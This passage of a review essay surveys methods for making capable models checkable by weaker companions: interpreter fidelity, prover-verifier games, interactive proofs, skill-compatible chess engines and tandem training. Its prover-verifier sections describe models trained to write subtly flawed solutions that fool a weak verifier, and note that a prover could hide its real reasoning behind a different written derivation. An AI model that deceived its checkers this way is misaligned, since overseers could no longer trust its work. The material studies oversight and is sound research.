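As a control, they also trained interpreters on frozen classifiers that had been trained only for accuracy. Fidelity was still high. High fidelity after joint training is therefore not evidence that the joint training changed the classifier, unless it clearly exceeds the fidelity of an interpreter trained on a frozen one.

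### What the fidelity scores measure

| Method | What the penalty acts on | What fidelity measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tree regularisation | Average number of questions in a tree fitted to the network | Share of test cases with the same answer |
| Rule co-learning | Divergence from the rules on artificial examples | Share of test cases on which a tree fitted afterwards gives the same answer |
| Logistic-regression companion | Divergence from the companion on training examples | How well the capable model's scores rank the companion's labels |
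| Local linear penalty | Error of a linear fit around each training example | Squared error of a linear explanation near test examples |
| Attached interpreter | Disagreement with the interpreter, plus terms on its attributes | Share of test images with the same predicted class |

All five scores are averages over data similar to the training data, and none measures a computation. The shares of matching answers are also limited because, with two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever a network and its tree disagree, so any extra accuracy the network has must come from those disagreements.

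On the credit data from Nanfack and colleagues, the network was right on 75.65% of applications after co-learning and its tree on 71.55%, and they disagreed on 18.5%. These figures imply that the network was right and the tree wrong on 11.3% of applications, and the reverse on 7.2%. The tree can't explain the network's decisions on that 11.3%, which are the reason to use the network instead of the tree.

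Average fidelity can also hide a complete failure on a small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and the tree disagrees with the network on all of them but matches it on everyone else. Fidelity is still 99%. A typical test set might contain too few of these patients to reveal the problem. The sepsis data had 294 test patients, of whom about three would have a condition this rare.

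Path length is an average too. If 99% of patients need 5 questions and 1% need 50, the mean is 5.45, so a network can handle rare patients in a very complicated way with little effect on the average. Wu and colleagues chose the average over the total number of questions in the tree partly because they didn't want to penalise accurate trees that need more involved logic for a few outliers. That helps accuracy, but it leaves the rare cases hardest to check.

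A guarantee for the local linear penalty has the same weakness. In a shorter workshop paper with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) bound the average error of linear explanations on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error exceeds the average over n training points by at most √(C² · ln(1/δ) / 2n), where C is the largest error possible at any point. For 10,000 points, C = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012. Even with zero training error, the bound would allow the largest possible error at about one new point in 80. The proof also requires the network to be fixed before the points are drawn, but the network learned from those same points. The improvement in fidelity on test data is better evidence for the claim.

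### A simple function and a readable computation

Even perfect fidelity on every possible input would not establish which strategy the network uses. In an invented example, one part of a network passes on its first input, x₁, and two other parts each compute the same complicated quantity h(x) from all the inputs. The output is x₁ + h(x) − h(x), which always equals x₁. A tree that tests only whether x₁ is above zero always gives the right yes-or-no answer, with a path length of 1. The network still computes h(x) twice, and its internal activity would be hard to follow.

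Real networks are unlikely to cancel so neatly, but any two networks with the same input-output function produce the same tree and therefore have the same true path length, however different they are inside. The second network in tree regularisation takes the weights as input, but only to estimate this path length, which is a property of the function. If training favoured one of two such networks over the other, the cause would be errors in the estimate or the rest of the training procedure.

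A simpler function is still useful. If a tree matched a network on all inputs, people could use the tree to predict the network's answers, and they would know that no feature missing from the tree could affect them. The stepped boundaries in the square suggest that tree regularisation can simplify a network in this way when there are two inputs. The sepsis data have 35 measurements for every hour, too many to check every combination, so even if the tree and network agree closely on test patients, the network could still use something else when features that usually vary together do not.

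Letting the readable model make the decision avoids this uncertainty. In Wang and Lin (2019), *Hybrid Predictive Model*, rules decide the cases they cover and pass the rest to a black box. The rules are therefore an exact account of every decision they make. This makes the combined system more legible without changing the black box or its strategy. Parekh and colleagues likewise suggest using their interpreter as the final classifier, which would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.5% to 84.0%.

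### Correcting the readable model and training the network on it

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) edits the companion and then transfers the edit to the network, an image classifier. The companion is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for named concepts such as "shade of purple" and predicts the class from those scores. The method fits this model to the classifier's outputs for the classes that the classifier most often confuses. An algorithm then finds the concepts that contribute most to errors and sets their weights to zero. Finally, the classifier trains to match the edited model on the confused classes and a frozen copy of itself on all the others.

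Accuracy rose in every experiment, usually by about one point or less and at most by 2.64 points. As a control, Xiong and colleagues removed concepts at random. Across the six classifier-dataset combinations they compared, random removal produced about 42% of the total gain, so much of the improvement didn't depend on identifying the harmful concepts.

The readable model's match to the classifier was fairly stable while the model covered fewer than a quarter of the classes, but became much worse when it covered all of them. This fits the reasoning behind regional trees that a simple model may describe part of a network's behaviour well even if it describes the whole badly.

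Xiong and colleagues also looked at the classifier's internal features. It had mistaken sword lilies for bougainvillea, apparently because the two flowers share a feature at their centre. After the edit, that feature's influence score in a middle layer fell from 0.11 to 0.05. This is more direct evidence of a changed strategy than any fidelity score, because it concerns the information behind an answer. However, they chose the example from images that the procedure had corrected, where some internal change was expected. Stronger evidence would be a similar fall across randomly chosen images of the two flowers, and a smaller fall when random concepts are removed instead.

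## What does a model learn when a small verifier must be able to check its work?

A decision tree can imitate a network only where a tree describes the task well. Prover-verifier training doesn't have this limit, because the companion only has to check the capable model's answers, not reproduce them. The capable model can solve a problem in any way, as long as it writes a solution the companion accepts. The experiments measure only outputs, namely accuracy, verifier scores and the text of solutions.

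### Proofs from an untrusted source

In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier that the answer to some question is "yes". The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. A verifier needs both properties to be useful, since one that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

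*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a way of training neural networks. In one task, a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus, and the question is whether the plus is a particular colour. The prover sees the whole grid and sends the verifier a message made of numbers. The verifier sees only part of the grid and can use the message to choose which part.

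The verifier's loss is the cross-entropy with the true label. The prover's loss has the same form, but its target is "yes" for every image:

- Verifier: −log p(true label)
- Prover: −log p(yes)

Here p is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer after reading the message. When the true answer is yes, the same outcome lowers both networks' losses, but when it is no, the prover's loss falls only if the verifier makes a mistake.

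The networks learned a sensible check in which the prover sends the location of the plus and the verifier looks there. If the plus has the wrong colour, the prover sends the location of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

The verifier could have been accurate during training only because it relied on a "tell", some feature of the prover's messages that happened to go with the right answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, then optimised the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true case and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the truth, accepted every false case in the same test.

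The prover learned to report a location that the verifier could use, but Anil and colleagues didn't examine how its layers find the plus.

### Why the verifier moves first

The order in which the players choose their strategies determines whether a useful check can emerge. In game theory, a strategy is a player's whole rule for acting, which here is a network's weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which differ in who chooses first and when the players see the problem.

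If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a rule, it can choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever suits that problem. It then has no reason to read the message.

If the prover chooses first, it does best to send messages that reveal nothing. Suppose half the answers are yes. With useless messages, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, so the prover's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With informative messages, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 0.99 when the answer is yes and 0.01 when it is no. The prover's average loss would then be (0.01 + 4.61)/2, or 2.31. Anil and colleagues call this outcome "flood-the-zone", after a media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

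The prover's incentive changes when the verifier commits first to a rule such as "accept only if the patch at this location holds the right plus". The prover now fails in false cases whatever it sends, so it can lower its loss only by sending the right location in true cases. This arrangement is called a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium: the prover gives its best response to the verifier's strategy, and the verifier chooses the strategy that works best given that response. Anil and colleagues prove that, if the verifier chooses before seeing the problem and a perfect check exists, these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

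When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a good protocol is still an equilibrium. So is a pair in which the prover sends useless messages and the verifier ignores them, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

The prover, rather than the verifier, can lead in games of this kind. It leads in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) because the proof fixes the prover's strategy before constructing its opponent's.

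### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to grade-school mathematics. Their verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, then gives a score for how likely the final answer is to be right. In the theoretical version the score runs from 0 to 1, and they define two properties:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier scores it 1.
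- Soundness: whenever any prover from the same model family writes an incorrect solution, the verifier scores it 0.

Restricting soundness to one model family makes the question narrower than in classical theory, because the verifier only has to reject false claims from systems like the one it is checking.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this completeness condition mixes accuracy with checkability. A model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the rest. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "checkable".

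In Kirchner and colleagues' game, one prover plays two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct and convincing solutions, and in its sneaky role it should write incorrect and convincing ones. Let h and s be the solutions it writes in these roles, v the verifier's score, and c the correctness of a solution (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0). Averaged over problems, the players' utilities are:

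- Verifier: −½ · l(v(h), c(h)) − ½ · l(v(s), c(s))
- Prover: ½ · r(v(h), c(h)) + ½ · r(v(s), 1 − c(s))

The loss l is zero only when the score equals the correctness. The second argument of the prover's reward r is 1 when the solution fits the role. Any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't. Among those that fit, a higher score must earn more.

Under these conditions, Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players are at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In the main step of the proof, the verifier's loss must be zero at equilibrium because a perfect verifier would have zero loss. If some incorrect solution could still score above zero, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by writing it, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

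The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models can represent only some mappings, and their solutions vary from one attempt to the next. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that nothing guarantees that training will find an equilibrium efficiently.

The theorem also does not guarantee legible solutions. The proof allows a perfect verifier, which could solve each problem itself and read only the final answer. Completeness and soundness would then hold even if the prover wrote nonsense above a correct answer. Any pressure towards readable steps has to come from the verifier's inability to solve the problems unaided, which the theorem does not assume.

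### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues divide the training problems into two halves, one for each player, and run several rounds. Each round has these steps:

1. Collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. Train a new copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. If it scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of ranking them correctly, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31.
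3. Freeze the verifier and return the prover to its original weights.
4. Train the prover by reinforcement learning on its own problems, choosing its role at random for each one. The prompt for the sneaky role asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and tells the model not to point it out.

The only change between rounds is the mixture of solutions that the verifier learns from. The procedure only loosely follows the order of moves in the theorem, because this verifier learns from the prover's past responses, whereas a true leader would anticipate the next one.

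The reward that worked best gives priority to convincing the verifier. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each score. A solution with an above-average score earns that centred score if it fits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1. The table applies this rule to four solutions, along with an alternative that Kirchner and colleagues also tried. The alternative pays the verifier's score for solutions that fit the role and a constant −2 for the rest. (It uses uncentred scores, which are taken to be the same here.)

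| Solution | Centred score | Preferred reward, helpful role | Preferred reward, sneaky role | Alternative reward, helpful role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Under the preferred reward, the helpful prover gets the same penalty for an unconvincing correct solution as for an unconvincing wrong one, so it gains nothing from being right unless the verifier can tell. This breaks the theorem's condition that solutions fitting the prover's role always get a higher reward. For example, a wrong solution with a centred score of 0.5 gets −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for an unconvincing correct solution. The alternative reward comes closer to the theorem but led to worse training.

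The reason seems to be the kind of giveaway that worried Anil and colleagues. Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so if the two roles develop different styles, the verifier can learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics. To measure this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the preferred reward, the classifier separated the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance throughout the last. With the alternative reward, it separated them easily throughout training. Style was correlated with correctness under the alternative reward, as colour is with shape in the tinted digits example, but here the companion was the model at risk of learning the wrong feature.

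### What changes over the rounds

Within each round, the verifier's scores rise for both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The sneaky prover's incorrect solutions eventually score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Reaching that point takes more training steps with each new round.

This could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing one set of weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers that were only sneaky. These provers attacked each round's verifier using three rewards, one of which depended only on the verifier's score. They also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. The verifiers also became better at picking out the helpful prover's correct solutions when equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones were available.

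The flaws in the sneaky solutions became harder to find. In an early solution, the prover adds 45 and 90 minutes to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later one, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The prover's only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

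Some late flaws are less subtle, such as another solution from the same stage that gives the number of days in November as 11. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions show the general trend more reliably than individual examples. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the errors became more localised but GPT-4 could still find them.

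The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, though it stayed below that of a prover trained only for correct answers. Since the prover starts each round from the same weights, better verifiers are one likely cause, and longer training may be another. In these runs, Kirchner and colleagues ended a round when the sneaky solutions became as convincing as the helpful ones, so later rounds lasted longer. They saw no qualitative difference in runs with a fixed number of steps, but the size of the improvement may still depend on the stopping rule.

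The helpful solutions also stayed coherent and well structured, and people with limited time judged them more accurately in later rounds. It isn't clear how much of this style came from the training. The original prover had already learned from human-written derivations, and its prompt asked for an explanation of every step. Training for correctness alone had pulled the text away from that style. The verifier's main effect may have been to prevent this drift by giving low scores to solutions unlike the correct ones it had seen.

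### How weak should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's. Training dynamics were similar when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, though larger verifiers in this range were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

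When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one problem, the task is to find the age of a man who is five times as old as his daughter, who is three times as old as a three-year-old. The correct answer is 45, but the prover repeatedly writes that it will define some useful concepts and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

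When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. A verifier of equal size may also be able to solve the problems itself, which would remove much of the pressure on the prover to write readable steps.

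They caution that poor hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, might explain the failures at both extremes of verifier size. They tuned the mixture of past solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and used the same mixture for every other size. All the experiments used the same fairly easy dataset, so a verifier large enough for this task may be too small for harder mathematics.

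Kim and Lee later tried ordinary prover-verifier training on open models, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and a 7-billion-parameter prover. They found a much larger loss of accuracy, with the prover reaching 22.3% compared with 57.0% for a model trained for correctness. In their own method, a separate model rewrites finished solutions, and the rewrites generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. Legibility improved little with a half-billion-parameter verifier. They judged legibility by reading samples, so this is weak evidence about the best verifier size.

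The gap will also grow if the capable model improves and the verifier doesn't. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them, without training either. Mistakes by stronger writers were harder to catch. Weak writers tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Sneaky training produces similar errors on purpose, which is a reason to include it. But a verifier trained on one generation of provers may not have seen the mistakes that the next generation makes.

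### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the verifier reads one message and then decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a single message limits what the verifier can check, and that the original equilibrium theorem depends on the check being perfect.

Classical interactive proofs allow some error. A verifier is still useful if it accepts every true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 5/8. If it repeats the check ten times with fresh random choices and requires a pass each time, a false claim succeeds with probability at most (5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.9%. Hammond and Adam-Day construct such a verifier for a small problem with four possible inputs. The prover in their example gets one false input accepted 3/8 of the time, but could raise this to 5/8 by sending a different message. The prover and verifier therefore form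 a valid proof system but are not at an equilibrium of the original game.

Their replacement game, called nip, lets the two models exchange several messages and changes both losses. The verifier minimises M + F, where M is its highest error rate on any true case and F is its highest error rate on any false case. The prover minimises M − F. They prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this game.

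Using the highest error rate keeps an average from hiding failures on rare cases. But nobody can measure that rate from a finite sample. Training the verifier as a true leader would also require calculating how the prover's weights would respond to each change in the verifier's, which is impractical for large networks. The experiments used simpler training methods than the theory calls for.

In one experiment, the models had to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure. Under the nip protocol, the verifier could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other, and it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement. In the original game, this was because the verifier can't ask the prover anything. The benefit of nip was greatest for verifiers too small to solve the task alone.

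A harder experiment used Python programs, half of which had a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both learned over eight rounds from conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly. All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The best, nip and a version with two provers that the verifier can cross-examine, gained about 11%.

Some of that advantage came from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone began by rejecting too many programs, and training only on its correct decisions made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its decisions with the true labels during training, its average accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' averages changed little. For every protocol, the change reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts.

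Hammond and Adam-Day also include zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that an answer is right but reveal nothing else. They trained a version of their game in which the prover was penalized for revealing more, and leakage generally fell as the penalty rose. A verifier can therefore check an answer, in principle with full soundness, without learning anything about how the prover found it.

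They warn that none of this guarantees safety in real applications, because the strong results of complexity theory don't apply to trained networks. They also point out that the method trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one.

### Verification that leaves the capable model unchanged

Several later systems use a prover and a verifier without changing the capable model's weights. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has two frozen language models question and answer each other. The verifier sees the prover's answer, its supporting claims and a paragraph of reasoning, but not its chain of thought. The paper does not claim formal soundness, because the prover may persuasively defend a wrong answer. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a verifier for a fixed model and uses it to improve that model's results.

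Such systems leave the capable model's weights unchanged, so any better results come from filtering its attempts or prompting it to try again, not from a new strategy in the weights. Studies that do train the prover need to separate these effects from changes in the prover itself, for example by testing its solutions without a verifier, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they measured the helpful prover's accuracy.

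*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) does train models that search for evidence and write answers from it. It uses noisy evidence in place of a sneaky prover. This takes less compute than training a sneaky prover, but noise doesn't adapt to the verifier's weaknesses as a trained opponent does.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to "self-proving models", which are trained to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier is sound against every prover, but the prover's ability to convince it is still an average over problems. The approach works only for tasks where someone can write the verifier. No one has a complete set of rules for checking an argument in ordinary language, so Kirchner and colleagues had to train theirs.

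### Checkable text and the strategy behind it

Accuracy, verifier scores, steps until a successful attack and ratings of solutions are all measured from what the prover writes, so they can't distinguish between two provers that write the same text but work differently internally.

The sneaky role shows how a prover's written solution could differ from the computation behind it. To write a wrong solution on purpose, a model has to avoid the right answer, and the surest way to do that is to work it out first. Kim and Lee gave their sneaky model the correct answer so that it wouldn't have to solve the problem implicitly. Without that help, a sneaky prover may compute the correct answer internally while writing a derivation of another one. The helpful prover has the same weights, so it could also reach an answer one way and write a different derivation for the verifier. No one has examined the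 internals of these provers to check whether this happens.

There is also reason to expect the prover's strategy to change somewhat. Kirchner and colleagues trained the chain of thought itself and gave the prover no private space for working, so a prover that relies on its written steps must compute differently when those steps change. But a large model may be able to solve many grade-school problems without written steps.

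A partial test is to cut the written reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) stopped a model's reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word) and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If that answer is as likely near the start as at the end, the later reasoning had little effect on it. They also deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer the answer, with and without the question. If the reasoning is enough to determine the answer, seeing the question should make no difference.

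Training a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle made its reasoning affect its answers less on 19 of them. On 17, the reasoning became less likely to be enough on its own to establish the answer. On 18, the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy, so the written reasoning had not been needed. Adding rewards for both measures raised them without lowering accuracy.

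The sufficiency reward resembles prover-verifier training because both require text that another model can use. However, Kirchner and colleagues report no test of how much their provers' answers depend on the written steps. Cutting the helpful prover's solutions short in each round would show whether its answers came to depend more on the steps its verifier accepts.

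## What does a model learn when a weaker partner must be able to continue its work?

A partner that takes over halfway through a solution has to build on it, while a verifier only has to judge it. Researchers have trained models with such partners in chess and mathematics. Their evidence comes from the models' outputs (moves, written solutions and the probabilities models assign to words). A chess engine that plays a different move has made a different choice, but a language model that writes a different sentence may only have reworded the same solution.

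### Chess engines with a weaker teammate

Strong chess engines often recommend moves that people can't follow up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, count a move as interpretable to a weaker player if that player can find an effective way to continue. To train for this, they put two engines on each side of the board. The senior was normally Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that plays well above human level. The junior was Maia, a network that imitates human players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. Before each move, a coin flip decided which teammate would play, and the two couldn't consult each other.

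The researchers built three new seniors for this game but trained only one, the "attuned" engine. They generated 10,000 games between two Leela–Maia teams and continued training Leela's network on those games. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the engine uses both to search through possible continuations. After the extra training, the network's estimates reflect games in which Maia makes half the moves. In such games, a position should be worth less if winning depends on the next player finding one very difficult move.

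The other two seniors needed no new training. The "tree" engine adds a search to Maia's network. The "expector" simulates the next two moves for every possible result of the coin flips, then picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. The table gives each senior's share of the available points, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% is an even match.

| Senior | Paired with Maia, against Leela and Maia (%) | Alone, against Leela (%) |
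|---|---|---|
| Attuned engine | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 14.0 |
| Tree engine | 56.5 | 0.5 |
| Maia | 7.5 | 0.0 |

All three new seniors were better partners than Leela but much weaker players. The attuned engine's advantage is small but repeatable, since eight training runs scored between 53.5% and 56.0%. Maia's own result as a senior rules out the explanation that a partner does well just by being weak or by resembling the junior.

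### How the engines' play changed

Hamade and colleagues scored every move by how much it reduced the team's chance of winning, as judged by Leela. The expector's moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela's moves. But the expector's junior lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior. When the two teammates' losses are added together, the expector's team lost 0.63 points less. The attuned engine's own moves were also worse than Leela's and its junior's moves better, but the differences were smaller, for a net gain of 0.16 points.

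Both juniors were the same network, so the seniors must have caused the difference between them. A senior could trick the opposing junior into an immediate mistake, help its own junior with its next move, or steer the game towards positions that suit its team later. The attuned engine tricked the opposing junior a little and showed no sign of helping its own junior's next move. Most of its influence came from the positions it reached. In positions its own team had faced, the opposing Maia lost 4.46 points on its next move after the attuned engine moved and 4.33 after Leela moved. In positions Leela's team had faced, it lost 3.95 and 3.87. Switching the senior therefore changed the loss by about 0.1 points, while switching the set of positions changed it by about 0.5.

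This is probably the clearest case of a companion changing a capable model's choices, since there was no wording to change. The change was modest, because the attuned engine's moves still resembled Leela's much more than Maia's. When Hamade and colleagues trained a variant of the network to predict Leela's moves but not Maia's, the engine played better alone, scoring 36.5% against Leela, but was a worse partner, scoring 52%. They suspect that learning Maia's moves lets the search account for what Maia would do. That would be a real change of strategy, but they inferred it from results and did not examine the search.

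It's less clear that the engines became easier to follow. A version of the expector that only tried to trick the opposing junior scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own junior scored 57.0%. Exploiting a weak opponent therefore helped more than supporting a weak partner, and exploiting an opponent has nothing to do with legibility. This complication is specific to chess, because language models that solve problems with a partner have no opponent to exploit.

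The seniors also adapted to a particular kind of partner. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish, an engine with a very different design, until it was about as strong as Maia. The attuned engine scored 44% with this unfamiliar junior, worse than even. An attuned engine trained with the weakened Stockfish scored 51% with it and 48.5% with Maia. Differences between human-like juniors mattered less. The expector, which used a general Maia model to predict its partner, did better than Leela with 18 of 23 juniors that each imitated a particular person, though its median score was only 53.3%.

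In the hand-and-brain variant, the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses the move. The attuned engine and Maia would have chosen the same move 52% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela and Maia. Greater agreement alone does not explain the gain, because Maia playing without a senior, and so with nothing to conflict with its choices, scored only 40% against the pair of Leela and Maia. A senior sometimes has to correct its junior, and a capable model that simply copied its companion could not do so.

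### Random turns at word boundaries

Tandem training applies the coin flip to text. The junior is frozen, and the joint solution receives one reward. In the version by West and colleagues, both models read the solution so far and propose the next token. When the active model's proposal would begin a new word, a coin flip decides which model continues. The writer changes at about half the word boundaries, and half of those changes are to the junior, so the junior takes over about 50 times in a 200-word solution.

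Small improvements to each handoff are valuable when there are many handoffs. Suppose a solution passes to the junior 20 times, and each handoff independently has a 0.05 probability of derailing it. The chance that no handoff derails it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the senior's writing lowers the probability to 0.01, that chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With 50 handoffs, the same improvement raises it from 8% to 61%.

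This works without anyone having to define clear writing, but the reward goes up just as much if the senior learns to correct the junior's mistakes without becoming any more legible. For example, if the junior still goes wrong at 5% of handoffs and the senior corrects four out of five of these mistakes, 1% of handoffs derail the solution, the same as if the junior had gone wrong at only 1% of handoffs and the senior had corrected nothing.

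Turn-taking also depends on the choice of unit. Jiao and colleagues prefer words to sentences because a senior could keep control by never ending its sentence, and they prefer words to tokens because switching within a word breaks up the text.

### Notation that disappeared

West and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family now far behind the best systems. The senior had trained on GSM8K's sample solutions, which repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, as in "$14 / $2 = «14/2=7»7". The junior was a general chat version that doesn't use this notation. The senior's "jargon" is easy to measure because a computer can count the brackets.

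Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's solutions contained the notation, and after 20 updates none did. Over those updates, the senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. As a control, West and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to solutions that the senior wrote alone. 99% of those solutions still contained the notation, so reinforcement learning by itself did not remove it.

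It is harder to say whether the handoffs removed the notation. In the main experiments, the training algorithm raised the probability of every word in a successful joint solution, including the junior's words, so the senior was learning to imitate the junior's text as well as to work with it. The control contained no junior text, so it can't separate the effect of imitation from that of the handoffs. A later version reduced the weight on the junior's words to a fifth and learned from failed solutions too. The notation still disappeared, which suggests that imitation at full weight wasn't necessary, though some imitation remained.

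The later version's accuracy also stayed at around 40%. The senior evidently solved these problems about as well without the bracketed calculations, so they were probably not important to how it reached its answers. If so, dropping them changed little besides its written reasoning.

The other experiments changed the language of the solution. When the GSM8K-trained senior worked with juniors prompted in German, French or Serbian, it switched from English to the junior's language within 50 updates. The switch took 80 updates with a Bulgarian-speaking junior. In another setting, senior and junior were the same chat model prompted in two different languages. The senior usually switched to the junior's language within 20 updates, but it wrote in English for a while first, even when neither model had started in English. The joint solutions began as a mixture of two languages, which seemed to confuse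 both models until they fell back on English, and the solutions that did so succeeded more often. A French solution and a German one can follow identical steps, so these results show how readily a senior changes language but not whether it solves problems differently.

### Tandem training on competition mathematics

Jiao and colleagues brought the method closer to how developers now train reasoning models. Their senior and junior both began as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The junior stayed frozen while the senior trained on about 40,000 competition problems, so the gap in ability between them developed during training.

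The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight solutions to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, each right solution gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in positively weighted solutions more likely and those in negatively weighted solutions less likely. In the tandem version, the update applies only to the tokens the senior wrote, so the senior is no longer trained to imitate the junior directly, as it was in the earlier experiments. The rest of the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Long formulas contain few word boundaries, so the program also flips the coin after 32 tokens without a boundary.

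The tests used four sets of mathematics problems. A model passes a problem if at least one of four attempts is right. In the handoff test, the two models alternated at every paragraph break. The last column shows the junior's surprisal, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token in a solution the senior wrote alone. Lower surprisal means the text is more predictable to the junior.

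| Training | Alone (%) | With handoffs (%) | Share of solo score retained (%) | Junior's surprisal (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, stopped at step 120 | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2 | 0.114 |
| Ordinary plus weak KL penalty | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3 | 0.131 |
| Ordinary plus strong KL penalty | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0 | 0.114 |
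| Tandem, best checkpoint (step 120) | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8 | 0.118 |

The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score when it shared the work, and the ordinarily trained one kept 94.3%. This ratio, called handoff robustness, can rise because the team does better or because the senior does worse alone. Dividing the tandem team's score by the ordinary model's solo score of 55.56 gives 98.5%. So about 4.2 points of the 5.5-point difference come from better teamwork, and the other 1.3 from the tandem senior's slightly lower solo score.

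The advantage in teamwork is probably real, but it isn't large. Each score in the table has a standard error of about two points. In more sensitive comparisons on the same problems, the tandem senior led by 1.88 points with handoffs (one-sided p = 0.01). This test left out OlympiadBench, which has more than half of the problems, although the tandem senior led there too. Jiao and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its performance under its own kind of training, which should favour the tandem model in the handoff test and the ordinary model when working alone.

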